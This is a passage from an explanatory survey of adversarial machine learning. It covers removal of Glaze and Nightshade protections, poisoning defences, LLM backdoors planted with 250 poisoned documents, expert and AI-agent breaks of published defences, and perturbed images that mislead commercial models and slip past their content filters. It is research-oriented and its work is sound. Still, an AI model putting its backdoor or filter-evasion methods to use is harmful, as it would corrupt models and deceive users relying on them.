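Hönig and colleagues also picked the most successful of four methods for each image, which brought the rate for most Glaze-protected artists to about 50%. This comparison favours the forger, who gets four attempts against one. If all five images were equally good, the best of the four would win about 80% of the time. But a real forger can also make several attempts and keep the best.

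The figures vary widely between artists, and each artist's rate is based on only ten images per method. The judges were online workers, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Buyers of digital art may not be experts either, so the judges' opinions are still relevant to whether forgeries could take an artist's customers.

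Noisy upscaling relied on techniques that existed before the protection tools did, so some forgers could have used it from the start. Hönig and colleagues argue that the problem arises because an artist has to publish a protected picture before the forger chooses how to train on it.

### The toolmakers' reply

Glaze's developers confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of version 1's protection and some of version 2.0's. They objected that it often damaged the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work, so a forger who removed more of the protection also lost more of the style. Part of the damage came from their own version of the attack, and they reported getting better images with the original code after Hönig and colleagues sent it to them.

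The Glaze team released Glaze 2.1 with changes to resist the attack. They also rejected the idea that imperfect protection is worse than none, and compared Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which remain useful although attackers keep finding ways around them. They wrote that artists would update their tools and "re-glaze their images as needed".

The comparison with spam filters is only partly right. A spammer has to start again when a filter is updated, because the new version checks every message that arrives afterwards. An updated version of Glaze protects new pictures, but a forger can still train on old ones downloaded earlier or found in an internet archive. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures to copy a style.

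But artists lose commissions now, so a tool that deters unskilled forgers for a year may be worth using even if it later fails. Glaze's developers describe it as help for artists until laws and regulations catch up. They say on its website that it is not a permanent solution, and cite Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument. Whether such a tool helps or harms artists depends largely on what they would do without it. An artist who would post a picture anyway loses only a little image quality by protecting it, but one who posts it only because they trust the tool may end up worse off.

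### LightShed and Nightshade

Glaze's developers keep its source code private to make adaptive attacks harder. This secrecy has limited effect, because anyone who can use the program can make as many pairs of original and protected pictures as they like. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such examples to train a system that recognises protected pictures and removes the protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the removal as estimating the changes the tool made and subtracting them from the picture.

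LightShed also works against Nightshade, which is designed to corrupt a model, for example by teaching it to associate a prompt with the wrong kind of picture. Glaze is designed only to stop a model from learning one artist's style. LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected by Nightshade and raised no false alarms on unaltered ones. In June 2025 the University of Cambridge reported that people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times.

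Nightshade can be useful even if companies detect its pictures. *Nightshade* (2023) argues that if companies learned to recognise the pictures and left them out of their training data, the tool would act as a "do-not-train" filter, which is what many artists want. This benefit is lost if a detector can also remove the changes, because a company can then train on the cleaned pictures. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed removes the changes effectively, but its detection rate does not measure how useful the cleaned pictures are for training.

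LightShed's creators describe their work as a chance for attacks and protections to "co-evolve", and their website offers the code only on request and for research. This could help new protections, but not pictures already online. In November 2026, the Glaze project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2 and announced support for newer graphics cards. The latest change it listed to counter an attack was in version 2.1, from 2024.

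### Poisons that trainers do not notice

Fawkes and Glaze are public tools, and their developers openly describe what they do. Someone who wants to plant a hidden fault in a model has no reason to publish the method. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) points out that this greatly changes the trainer's position. A trainer can measure a general drop in the model's performance and adjust the training until it disappears. But if the poisoning affects only one chosen image, or only images with a secret pattern, the model passes its usual tests and trainers have "no real way of noticing attacks".

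A trainer who doesn't suspect poisoning will probably run the usual training program, so in practice the trainer has already committed to it. A poisoner who can predict that program can train their own model the same way and design the poison against that model.

Geiping and colleagues built a defence for this situation by adapting adversarial training to poisoning. At each training step, their program poisons part of the current batch of images to make the network misclassify other images in the batch, then trains the network to label all of them correctly. The trainer doesn't have to know which image the real poisoner is targeting.

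They tested the defence against attackers who knew about it and trained their private copies with the same defence and settings. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the defence trained the model against the same kind of poison the attacker used.

| Attack | What the trainer trains | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | A whole new network | 90.0 | 0.0 |
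| MetaPoison | A whole new network | 69.5 | 10.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Only the last layer | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| Poison Frogs | Only the last layer | 100.0 | 15.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Only the last layer | 55.6 | 24.8 |

In one test, the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 92.0% to 88.6%. The defence shows that a poisoner can fail even when they know the trainer's method.

The low figures may understate how well these attacks can work. Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials per attack, and even zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They also designed the adaptive attacks on their own defence, as the designers of many broken defences had done. When they included the defence's random poisoning in the attacker's calculations, the attack got weaker, which they attributed to gradient masking. A better attacker might get around the masking,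 as Athalye and colleagues did for evasion.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where an attacker has many places to hide a few poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many it takes to plant a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

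The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't make the poison less effective. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words) out of 260 billion. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned already trained models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

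Waiting for a better model can defeat a cloak, but these results suggest it may not help against a backdoor. A cloak depends on peculiarities of particular extractors that a new extractor may not share. The poisoned documents contain a simple pattern, gibberish after the trigger, and a model that learns well from few examples should learn it easily. The evidence is limited because the models were different sizes of the same basic design.

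Souly and colleagues argue that publishing their results helps defenders more than attackers, partly because the poisoner has to choose the documents first, while the developer can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. But to use that advantage, the developer has to find 250 documents without knowing the trigger. By contrast, a trainer facing Fawkes or Nightshade can run the public tool and collect thousands of examples to learn from.

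More training may remove some backdoors by accident. In a separate test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would persist through the safety training that developers normally give a model before release.

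### When the trainer really moves second

A trainer has the advantage that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe only under certain conditions:

- **The poisoner can't change the data later.** This holds for any photo, picture or document that the trainer has copied. It fails if the trainer downloads everything afresh each time, because the poisoner can then replace old files with better ones.
- **The trainer can change the training method and is willing to.** A face-recognition company can do this cheaply by switching to a new extractor and recomputing the embeddings of its stored photos. Training a large language model again from the beginning costs far more, so its developer may keep a model that they suspect is poisoned.
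- **The trainer can find the poison or measure its effect, or a new method happens to resist it.** Public cloaking tools make detection easy, and some newer extractors resisted the cloaks without anyone looking for them. A secret trigger offers neither advantage.
- **Success is still worth having when it comes late.** A photo can identify someone ten years after they posted it. By contrast, finding a backdoor is little help if the poisoner has already used it to do serious harm.

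Face recognition meets all four conditions for most users. Style mimicry comes close, although a forger who has to wait two years for a good removal method may lose interest in the artist. Hidden backdoors usually meet only the first condition at training time. If the developer later learns the trigger, they can search the stored data for it, remove the documents that contain it and retrain. The poisoner cannot protect documents already collected.

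## What it costs an attacker to adapt: AI agents and deployed systems

An evasion attacker who moves second still has to find the weakness in the defence. This takes expertise, computing time, and some way to study or query the system. If that takes more resources than a successful attack is worth, even a badly flawed defence may protect its owner.

In most of computer security, people find the best attacks with help from automated tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that research on adversarial examples was an exception, because simple algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, break defences far more effectively than a person could. But when PGD fails against a new defence, someone still has to find out why and fix the attack.

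### A few hours of an expert's time

This repair usually takes only a few hours for a published defence, Carlini (2023) estimates in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*. AI-Guardian had appeared that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, with a claimed robustness of 98%. It depends on a secret. Before classifying an image x, the defender covers some of its pixels with a hidden pattern:

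t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z,

where M is a mask of ones and zeros that sets which pixels to keep, and Z is the pattern that fills the rest. The network labels ordinary images correctly but gives covered images shuffled labels, so a covered 3 might come out as "7". The defender then uses a secret table to turn the "7" back into a "3". An attacker may study the network and query the defended system, but doesn't know the mask, the pattern or the table.

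Carlini recovered all three on MNIST:

1. To find the mask, he submitted a black image and then 784 others, each with a single pixel turned on. If the pattern covers that pixel, the scores don't change.
2. To find the table, he checked which wrong label was easiest to reach from each digit on the undefended network. If covered 3s come out as "7", small changes push an ordinary 3 towards "7" more easily than towards any other digit.
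3. To find the pattern, he used gradient descent to search for the one that best reproduced the scores he had already collected.

Each step worked perfectly on all 100 networks he trained to test it. On the designers' own network, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25, the finished attack produced the chosen wrong label 92% of the time and cut accuracy to 0%, and the designers acknowledged that it worked.

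An attacker therefore needed 785 queries to learn the secret. A detector that stores queries might flag hundreds of almost identical black images, but Carlini also found an attack that needed no queries and was only somewhat less effective.

Carlini wrote none of the code. He described each step to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which usually produced a program in under a minute. He was still certain he could have written the code faster himself. The ideas were his, and GPT-4 implemented several bad ones without flagging any problems.

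He had picked AI-Guardian partly because its published results couldn't be right. According to the paper, attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2.0 succeeded less than 30% of the time. Pixel values range only from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 1.0 could replace any image with any other.

### Four versions of Sabre

In 2024 the same conference accepted Sabre, a defence that filters noise from each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at 8/255. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) broke the defence by changing one line of the published code. Diallo and Patras revised the code three times, and he broke each revision with a similarly small change.

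| Version | Fault | Carlini's change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The test replaced a useful gradient with a crude estimate | Use the real gradient | 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| First revision | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Ignore the rounding on the backward pass | 79% on MNIST, 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Second revision | A different rounding step had a gradient of zero | Leave out the rounding while building the attack | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
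| Third revision | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

The crude estimate in the original test came from BPDA, which Sabre didn't need because it already had a useful gradient.

The first revision of Sabre kept 79% accuracy on MNIST because it rounded every pixel to black or white, and the digits are already nearly black and white. This rounding seems to account for all the protection. Attacks reportedly succeeded 13% of the time against an older defence that used only the rounding, compared with 21% against this version of Sabre.

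Diallo and Patras finished releasing the second revision of Sabre on 27 May 2024, and Carlini broke it the same day. Diallo and Patras explained that by "adaptive attacks" they had meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. Their original tests therefore could not show that Sabre was robust to an attacker who moves second.

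Both cases show how little effort an expert needs to break a defence with obvious faults. They are weaker evidence about the average defence, because Carlini chose AI-Guardian for its warning signs, and Sabre's paper had similar ones.

### Agents that attack defences

*AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), measures whether AI agents can do this work without an expert. Agents are language models that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next.

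The researchers started their search for defences with 612,495 papers from the previous ten years. Automatic filters cut these to 1,652, from which the researchers picked 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. They could get the code from only 46 of these to run, mostly because the rest relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The 46 papers yielded 51 defences, since some contained several defences or had more than one implementation. The researchers also added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which contains published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

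For each defence, the agent receives the code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual perturbation budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' network would not count as broken, since the strongest attacks on record leave it with just over half. The set includes at least one defence based on adversarial training, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%.

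In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added results for Claude Opus 4 and for a combination of several agents. The table gives the percentage of defences broken.

| Agent | Exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. An agent's results on the exercises were therefore a poor guide to how well it could break defences in researchers' own code.

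The earlier version of the paper shows where the agents got stuck. Carlini and colleagues had them work in four stages: run the classifier, make it differentiable, try the fast gradient sign method, and extend that to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, where it couldn't get the classifier into a usable form. In most of the others, it either couldn't get a gradient or got one that was useless for the attack.

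Old software caused much of the agents' difficulty. They broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Giving an agent a published attack on the defence it was trying to break did not significantly improve its success.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 for each defence it tried to break. It succeeded on 13% of them, so each broken defence cost about $4, not counting the computer that ran the attack. But an attacker usually wants to break one particular system and can't choose the easiest of the 51 defences.

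These figures are from 2025. The public logs of the runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no results for 2026 models seem to have been published. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, especially at working with large and unfamiliar programs, so current success rates are probably much higher. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini* that a coding agent has also developed algorithms for attacking language models that outperform the published ones.

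Carlini and Tramèr both worked on the benchmark. In the 2020 paper, they and their coauthors had written that adaptive attacks could not be automated, but by 2025 agents had automated some of them.

### Cheaper ways to fool a system

Even a cheap adaptive attack may cost more than the alternatives. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that people could not notice, and found no compelling example:

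- Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to evade copyright filters, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with obvious cropping.
- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it.
- Someone who wants to pass a checkpoint by impersonating another person needs a disguise that also fools the guards.

An attacker who can't make a subtle change work may still succeed with an obvious one, so a defence against small changes has little security value if larger ones are easier to make. Gilmer and colleagues do accept that a less noticeable change may help an attacker avoid detection for longer.

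They also note that an imperfect malware detector can be useful. It may rely on features that are hard to change, or target unsophisticated attackers who have little to gain from evading it. The usual tests don't capture this benefit because they measure whether an attack exists within a budget, not how much effort an attacker would need to find it.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They concluded that attackers use simple tactics, and they called for threat models based on cost. Apruzzese reports in slides on the work that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, found no real incidents caused by adversarial examples.

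That is weak evidence, because a successful attack of this kind would be hard to notice, and a victim who saw the error might not know its cause. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore also obtained data from a security company's deployed phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. They published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded it. These data are more informative because the pages came from real attackers, but they cover only one company and one type of fraud.

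*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same objection about systems that look for intruders on a computer network. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients and usually can't query it. Many of the features the model measures depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The paper considers simple changes that require no knowledge of the model more practical.

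However, an attacker can search for a weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might use fuzzing, trying many random variations and keeping whichever works best. Gradients mainly help an attacker choose which parts of a file to change. A test that uses them can therefore find weaknesses that a random search might also find, but it may greatly understate how many attempts the random search would need.

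### Pictures that people and AI models see differently

Gilmer and colleagues challenged others to find a case in which the change has to be hard to see. Zhang and colleagues offer one in their 2026 study of commercial AI models. People now ask these models whether a news photograph is real, whether a medicine is safe or which product to buy, and they assume the model sees the same picture they do. If an attacker has visibly altered the picture, the user has a reason to doubt the answer.

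The attacker has only black-box access to these models, so the researchers transferred attacks from public models, usually with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing, and asked six models five times whether each was real. In another, they altered pictures of ten public figures so that each person would pass for each of the other nine, making 90 images. The table gives success rates in percent.

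| Model | Called a real event fake | Failed to name the right person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (a different version in each test) | 100.0 | 84.4 | 22.2 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 54.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5 | 95.6 | 35.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5 | 87.8 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

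The researchers left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the second test because both refuse to identify people in pictures. Hiding someone's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The figures in the first column are rough, since they come from only eight photographs. Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude was fooled in most cases, but Qwen was fooled in slightly under half.

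Some of the errors could cause serious harm. The researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, and asked six models whether it was safe during pregnancy. Five answered yes every time, while Gemini identified the medicine and gave a warning. In a shopping test, every model chose an Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung, but most switched to the Samsung after the researchers altered the Apple picture by at most 4/255.

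The researchers also attacked content filters. Three image generators refused to make cartoon versions of ten explicit pictures, but accepted 70% to 100% of requests that used altered copies. One of them refused every request to edit photographs of public figures, but accepted 86% once the researchers had altered the photographs. These attacks don't fully answer Gilmer and colleagues, because the person making the request knows about the change and only needs the picture to keep its content. The fact-checking and medical examples are a better answer because they depend on deceiving someone who is looking at the picture.

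### What limits these attacks

The attacks have several weaknesses. Models read text well, so a headline or a label on a box can reveal what the picture really shows. For the medicine boxes, the researchers had to raise the perturbation budget to 32/255. A long answer may also expose the attack by naming an object the user can't see. Even at 8/255, some changes are visible in high-resolution pictures.

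Changing what a model sees also doesn't give an attacker full control over what it says. A model that can search the web will not announce a celebrity's death because of an altered picture if it finds no other report of the death. In some attacks, the attacker therefore also has to write the question the model is asked.

Zhang and colleagues chose the pictures by hand and don't report any real attackers using the technique. Their results show that such attacks are now practical, but don't contradict Apruzzese and colleagues' finding about what attackers usually do.

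The attackers in these tests also made little use of the advantage of attacking second, because they didn't tailor the changes to any of the six models. A determined attacker could probably do better by testing several versions through a private account and publishing only one that worked. Even a defence that stopped 95% of attempts might not be enough against someone who could keep trying.

Zhang and colleagues don't expect a robust image model soon. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a similar problem with language models, where adaptive attackers defeated most of the twelve defences tested. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest changes to the systems around the model. A model could describe what it sees before answering, which would help users notice a mismatch, and cameras could attach cryptographic proof of where a picture came from. The researchers reported their findings to xAI,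 which runs Grok, in February 2026 and received no reply.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

Attacks on physical systems can be much cruder. In September 2026, the University of Florida described one in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). It affects stereo vision, which uses two cameras side by side to judge distance. Each point in the scene appears at a slightly different position in the two images, and the shift is larger for closer objects:

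distance = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels.

Suppose f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.3 metres. A car 15 metres away produces a shift of 20 pixels. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe in one image with the wrong stripe in the other. A shift of 30 pixels would put the car 10 metres away, and a shift of 10 would put it 30 metres away.

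The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system in the vehicle behind judged part of the first vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger automatic braking. A small pattern can cause this error if it is in the right place. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models.

This supports Gilmer and colleagues' view of attacks on physical systems, since the pattern is plainly visible and its effect doesn't depend on the details of one network. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Carmakers therefore have a reason to fix the problem even if nobody exploits it.

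As a defence for conventional algorithms, her team added software that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a false match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the university does not mention any attempt to design a new pattern to defeat them.
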